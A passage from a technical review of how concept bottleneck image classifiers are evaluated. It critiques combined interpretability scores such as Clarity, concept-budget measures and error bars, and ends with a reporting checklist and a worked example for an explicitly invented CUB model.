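S is sparsity, the average share of concepts that are inactive on an image. P is precision, the share of active concepts that human labels mark as present, and A is accuracy. A harmonic mean is pulled towards the smallest of its inputs, so it approaches zero if any of the three does.

Take a model with 100 concepts, of which ten are active on a typical image and four of those are really there. If it classifies 80% of images correctly, then S = 0.9, P = 0.4 and A = 0.8:

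Clarity = 3 / (1.11 + 2.50 + 1.25) = 0.62

Raising accuracy by 0.2, to a perfect 1.0, would lift Clarity only from 0.617 to 0.65. Raising precision by 0.2 would lift it to 0.74. Halving the number of active concepts, from ten to five, would lift it only to 0.625.

Clarity is a poor measure of how many concepts a model uses. Sparsity is close to 1 for any model with a long concept list and a reasonably short explanation, so it has little effect on the Clarity score. Panousis and Marcos found that leaving sparsity out did not change the ranking of their models. A developer can also raise sparsity by adding concepts that never become active. Ten active concepts out of 100 give a sparsity of 0.9, and the same ten out of 1,000 give 0.99.

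Computing precision requires concept labels for each test image, which few datasets have. For datasets without them, Panousis and Marcos suggest estimating precision, for example by editing a feature out of an image and checking whether the concept is no longer active, but they leave this to future work.

In a test of whether Clarity matches human judgment, 50 people saw the active concepts for a set of bird photographs and said whether they thought the model had classified each one correctly. Across eight models, average trust correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. With only eight models, that difference is too small to show that the combined score is better. The study also didn't test whether people's trust in the models was justified.

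### The activation threshold

Concept scores are usually continuous, so Clarity needs a threshold above which a concept counts as active. Panousis and Marcos tried a range of thresholds on a standard concept bottleneck model for CUB, refitting the final layer each time:

| Threshold | Active concepts (of 312) | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Published Clarity | Clarity by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
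| 0.0001 | 298 | 81.1 | 10.6 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 162 | 81.1 | 18.9 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 79.3 | 35.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 61.7 | 65.3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 15.4 | 87.8 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The concept predictor is the same in every row, yet Clarity ranges from 0.09 to 0.71. Panousis and Marcos pick the threshold that gives the highest Clarity on validation data. This is reasonable if everyone does it, but for this model it gives 61.7% accuracy when 81% was available.

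The last two columns differ because the published scores for this model match a version of Clarity without sparsity. The same results table uses the full formula for the best new model, which scores 0.72. The standard model looks clearly worse at 0.63, but it scores 0.71 with the full formula, nearly tying with the new model. However, the new model is about 16 points more accurate and the standard one is about 12 points more precise, so their similar Clarity scores don't show which would suit a particular use.

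### When a single score is useful

A combined score works best for choosing between versions of one model on one dataset, with the formula fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues varied how many class-specific concepts each class could have. Average accuracy rose sharply from zero to one such concept and levelled off after two, while CEA peaked at one. CEA gave them a reason to stop adding concepts that improved accuracy only slightly. Clarity can similarly help set an activation threshold if precision matters as much as accuracy.

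A combined score is much less useful for ranking different methods, because their developers may reasonably disagree about how much accuracy an extra concept should add to justify including it. Alshami and colleagues take this view in CBM-Bench, presenting its measures as a profile for diagnosing problems and not as a universal ranking. *AnyBottle* likewise assesses accuracy, compactness and the consistency of concepts separately. If one model has higher accuracy and fewer concepts than another, no formula is needed to rank them on those two measures. If it has higher accuracy but more concepts, the ranking depends on how much accuracy justifies an extra concept, which the people who will use the model should decide.

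## How to report accuracy under a small concept budget

Researchers who report accuracy at a stated budget don't have to decide how much accuracy a concept is worth, but they still have to choose the budget. Most of the comparisons above used five concepts.

### Why five

Srivastava and colleagues chose NEC = 5 so that people could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. They did not test whether another number would work better. Norrenbrock and colleagues had already chosen five based on research on short-term memory, and *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also cites working memory as a reason to keep explanations short. Memory limits are a weak argument for any particular number, because someone reading a list of concepts on a screen doesn't have to memorise it.

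The VLG-CBM paper includes a human study run on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raters saw the top five concepts from VLG-CBM next to the top five from another model and judged which explanation was more reasonable, on a scale from 1 (the other model's was strongly better) to 5 (VLG-CBM's was strongly better), with 3 as a tie. With 200 images and three raters per image, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV.

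The standard deviation was 1.54 in both comparisons. It would have been 1.41 if raters had picked the five answers equally often, so many must have chosen the answers at both extremes. With 600 ratings per comparison, the small average preference for VLG-CBM is probably real. But both explanations had five concepts, so the study can't show whether five is better than three or ten.

### What people can do with longer lists

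The study in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* varied the number of concepts. Its 125 participants guessed which of four classes the model predicted. One group saw ten example images for each class instead of a list of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image (seconds) | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
| Share of present concepts recognised (%) | 71.7 | 61.0 | 56.8 | – |
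| Model's prediction matched (%) | 64.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 60.0 |

The standard deviations are between 22 and 30 percentage points. If each group had about 31 people, the 15-point drop in recognition is probably real, but the differences in matching the model's prediction could easily be due to chance. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites this study as evidence that eight concepts are optimal for accuracy, but a lead of about one point is too small to support that claim.

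Nobody in the study worked with five concepts, but each additional concept took participants about 1.2 seconds, so a list of five might take 14 seconds, only three fewer than a list of eight. The researchers also asked participants which length they preferred, after showing them how often explanations of each length gave the model's actual prediction. Eight concepts were chosen by 28%, 16 by 33% and 32 by 21%. Only about 12% chose four, the shortest option. Most participants evidently thought a somewhat longer list was worth reading if it explained more predictions.

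These numbers don't translate directly into NEC, because participants apparently used one list for all four classes, as in a dense model.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) comes closer to five, with models that use six concepts. Participants chose between two classes with a model's help, and some of them saw which concepts it had detected. The results suggest that wrongly detected concepts can lead people to reject a correct prediction, which would make a short list of concepts less helpful. They also suggest that letting people correct the concepts may reduce this problem. The evidence is limited because no case had more than two wrong concepts.

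A longer list of concepts can add many wrong ones and few right ones. In an example from Panousis and Marcos, a photograph of chaparral, a kind of dry shrubland, has 13 attributes according to its human labels. One model selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were right. Another selected 54, of which 11 were right, so a reader would have to check 34 more concepts for one more correct one.

This evidence supports keeping concept lists well below 32, but it doesn't favor five in particular. Five is a useful convention mainly because earlier results use it. Du and colleagues compared their models at an NEC of about 30, which is close to the maximum that *Overlooked factors* recommends. A paper that reports accuracy only at that budget shows little about how a model performs with a list most people would want to read.

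### One budget, an average or a curve

ANEC-avg was meant to capture the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by averaging accuracy over six budgets from 5 to 30. But accuracy at NEC = 5 makes up only a sixth of the average, and very different models can get the same result. Suppose one model scores 70% at all six budgets, and another scores 55%, 68%, 72%, 74%, 75% and 76%. Both average 70%, but someone who needs explanations with five concepts would lose 15 percentage points of accuracy by choosing the second.

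The two measures can also rank models differently. In De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet tests, LF-CBM has higher accuracy than DN-CBM at NCC = 5 but lower average accuracy. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average over the five larger budgets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Backbone | NCC = 5 | Mean, 5 to 30 | Mean, 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 62.20 | 69.08 | 70.5 |
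| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 60.23 | 69.98 | 71.9 |

DN-CBM overtakes LF-CBM at some budget above five concepts, but these figures don't show which. The two methods also use different backbones, so the reversal may have little to do with the concepts. The results table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy without a bottleneck, 76.15%, but not CLIP's, so a reader can't tell which method lost more of its backbone's accuracy.

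An average can also make a serious weakness look minor. Switching M-CBM's labelling model to InternVL3.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy at NCC = 5 by 15.4 points but lowered the average by only 4.9 points.

It is better to report the whole curve of accuracy against budget, as Uyterlinde and colleagues do at budgets of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The right range of budgets depends on the dataset, as Chen and colleagues' results with nested concept lists show. On CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a face is labelled "attractive" from its other attributes, accuracy was 79.4% with eight concepts and 79.6% with all 40. On LAD, a dataset with 256 attributes, it was 7.8% with eight concepts, 35.4% with 32, 67.3% with 64 and 94.6% with 128. A curve from 5 to 30 concepts would be nearly flat on CelebA and would miss most of the rise on LAD.

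The curve should include budgets below five concepts, where the results on CUB exposed the problem with class-conditioned VLG-CBM. These extra points take little computation for a model with a sparse final layer, because the regularisation path already contains fits at many penalty strengths.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* suggests using such curves to choose the number of concepts, by finding where they level off. It measured how faithfully different methods explained already trained networks as the number of concepts grew. Only two methods, MCD and HU-MCD, improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful with few concepts and MCD with many, so their ranking also depended on the budget.

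The point where accuracy levels off is a less reliable guide for concept bottleneck models, because accuracy also levels off with random concepts. Leakage may begin contributing to accuracy well before the curve flattens.

### Concepts needed to reach a given accuracy

The same curve can also answer the reverse question of how many concepts a model needs to reach a given accuracy. *AnyBottle* reports this as C@90, C@95 and C@98, the smallest number of concepts that gives 90%, 95% or 98% of the model's own accuracy with its full list. Applying this to Chen and colleagues' results, using only the list lengths they tested, gives:

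| Dataset | Full list | Full accuracy (%) | C@90 | C@95 | C@98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 73.20 | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| LAD | 256 | 97.89 | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| CelebA | 40 | 79.58 | 8 or fewer | 8 or fewer | 8 or fewer |

This form suits someone who has a minimum acceptable accuracy and wants the shortest list that achieves it. It also shows how much the difficulty of a task matters. AnyBottle needs at most 27 concepts for C@90 on ten everyday categories, on ten dog breeds, and on a mixture of 20 animals and machines. On skin lesions it needs 135, and more than twice that for C@98. (M-CBM has only 73 concepts for the same seven lesion categories, but its backbone was trained on them and AnyBottle's was not.)

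These are counts of concepts that all classes share, so C@90 = 27 is not comparable to NEC = 27 in a sparse model. A paper could report the same thing for NEC or NCC, as long as it says which count it uses.

A larger problem is that the target depends on the model's own accuracy, which can make an inaccurate model look efficient. *AnyBottle* includes two models that sort sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, such as "methods" and "results". One needs about 47 concepts for C@90 and the other about 20. But the first has a full accuracy of 76.0%, so its target is 68.4%, while the second has a full accuracy of 43.8% and a target of 39.4%. Using a fixed accuracy as the target, or a share of the black-box accuracy, would avoid this when the models share a backbone.

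Where the curve is flat, a small change in accuracy can also change the result a lot. On CUB, the 98% target is 71.74%, and Chen and colleagues' model scored 71.80% with 32 concepts. If it had scored 0.1 points lower, C@98 would have doubled to 64, the next length they tested. Publishing the curve next to these numbers lets readers see when a model barely met the target.

### Error bars

The 2024 comparison has no error bars, but other experiments by Srivastava and colleagues give only indirect evidence that training noise is small for VLG-CBM. When they varied how often training cropped an image to a single concept's box, from never to 80% of the time, CUB accuracy at NEC = 5 stayed between 75.5% and 75.8%. This evidence doesn't apply to the other methods.

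One kind of error bar needs no extra training. A test set is a sample, and a different sample of the same size would give a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy p on n test images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% margin is about twice that. The table applies this to M-CBM at NCC = 5 and compares it with the spread over De Santis and colleagues' three training runs and the effect of changing the labelling model:

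| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy (%) | Spread over three seeds | Margin from test-set size | Change with InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | about 5,800 | 73.70 | ±0.13 | ±1.1 | −2.3 |
| ISIC2018 | about 1,500 | 72.75 | ±0.10 | ±2.3 | −5.4 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 72.18 | ±0.21 | ±0.4 | −15.4 |

The spread over seeds is the smallest figure in every row, but it leaves out variation from labelling, which may be the largest source. The last column overstates ordinary labelling noise, because switching to a weaker labelling model is a much bigger change than running GPT-4.1 again. Finding out by how much would require repeating the labelling.

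Even with a single labelling model, the labels depend on the procedure. GPT-4.1 agreed with CUB's human labels 69.5% of the time when it received images in grids of 25, as it did for M-CBM, and 74.0% when it received them one at a time. Without reference images showing the concept, agreement in grids fell to 65.9%. Labelling all of M-CBM's CUB concepts two more times would cost about $78, so repeated labelling is affordable on small datasets.

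When two models share a test set, the margins above overstate the uncertainty in the difference between their accuracies, because both models tend to get the same hard images wrong. A better method is to count the images that only one model gets right. If, out of n test images, only model A is right on b and only model B is right on c, A's lead is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. With 5,794 test images, b = 400 and c = 300, the lead is 1.7 points and the 95% margin is about 0.9, so A is probably better on this kind of image. This comparison still covers only one trained copy of each model.

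If the method chooses the number of concepts, that number needs an error bar too. On 15 kinds of machine, over three seeds, AnyBottle selected 143 ± 66 concepts under one stopping rule and 110 ± 14 under a slightly looser one, with almost the same accuracy. A single run could have made either rule appear to use far fewer concepts than it does on average.

### What to report

The count needs a precise definition. In Uyterlinde and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, LF-CBM scored 39.7% at K = 5. When they kept only its highest concept scores for each image, to match the number of active concepts in HypCBM, accuracy fell to 25.0%. If K had already limited LF-CBM to five active concepts per image, this step should have changed little. K may therefore limit something else in LF-CBM, such as weights, which makes the earlier per-image reading of K less certain.

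A report of accuracy under a concept budget should include:

1. The count and its settings. For NEC, this means the cut-off below which a weight counts as zero. For NCC, it means the coverage level, the classes included in the average and the way the logits are centred.
2. The value reached, as well as the target.
3. The bottleneck size and the used vocabulary.
4. The spread of nonzero weights across classes, or of contributing concepts for NCC.
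5. The backbone, its training data and its accuracy without a bottleneck on the same test images.
6. Accuracy at several budgets, including some below five, and with no limit.
7. A random-concept baseline of the same size at the same budgets. If the method labels images by concept name, the random words should go in before labelling.
8. The annotation method, including whether it looks for each concept in images of every class.
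9. The number of runs and what changed between them, such as the training seed or the concept labels.

### An example report

Here is how this might look for an invented model trained on CUB:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Count and settings | NEC, exact zeros only, GLM-SAGA with α = 0.99 |
| Value reached | 5.00, after deleting the 12 smallest of 1,012 weights |
| Bottleneck size | 300 concepts |
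| Used vocabulary | 240 concepts |
| Nonzero weights per class | Median 5, range 2 to 14 |
| Backbone | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
| Black-box accuracy | 76.7% |
| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | 72.4%, with a margin of ±1.2 from test-set size |
| Random-concept baseline | 67.6%, with random words replacing all 300 names before labelling |
| Annotation | A vision-language model checks each concept in images from all 200 species |
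| Runs | Three labelling runs with three training seeds each |
| Variation between seeds | Standard deviation of 0.2 points |
| Variation between labelling runs | 71.3%, 72.5% and 73.4% |
| Variation between random word lists | 66.9%, 67.5% and 68.4% |

The curve, with accuracy in %, is:

| NEC | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38.0 | 57.5 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
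| Random words | 27.0 | 47.0 | 58.8 | 67.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 74.9 |

With a limit of five concepts per class, the model is 4.3 points less accurate than its backbone. It loses 1.7 of those points even with no limit, so the limit accounts for the other 2.6. Raising the limit to ten would recover 1.6 points, which may not be worth doubling the length of each explanation.

The model reaches 72.4% accuracy and random words reach 67.6%, so most of the accuracy does not depend on the concept names. The model's 4.8-point lead is still convincing because its worst labelling run beats the best random list by 2.9 points. At NEC = 30 the lead is only 0.3 points, so results at that budget alone would give no evidence that the concepts matter.

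The concepts also show little sign of being proxies for species. The labelling covers every species, accuracy drops steeply below three concepts, and the 1,000 weights are spread over 240 concepts, or about four species per concept. Checking whether the concepts in an explanation are actually in the photograph would require a separate measure of precision.

How useful the model is depends on the reader's task. Someone checking one prediction usually has to read about five concepts, although at least one species has 14, while someone auditing the whole model has to examine 240.

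Suppose another paper reports 73.1% on CUB at NEC = 5, from a single run on a backbone with a black-box accuracy of 80%. Its model beats the invented model by 0.7 points, but the invented model's accuracy varies by 2.1 points between labelling runs. The other paper's model is also 6.9 points less accurate than its backbone, compared with 4.3 points for the invented model. Without a random baseline on the stronger backbone, the higher accuracy would be no reason to prefer the other paper's concepts.
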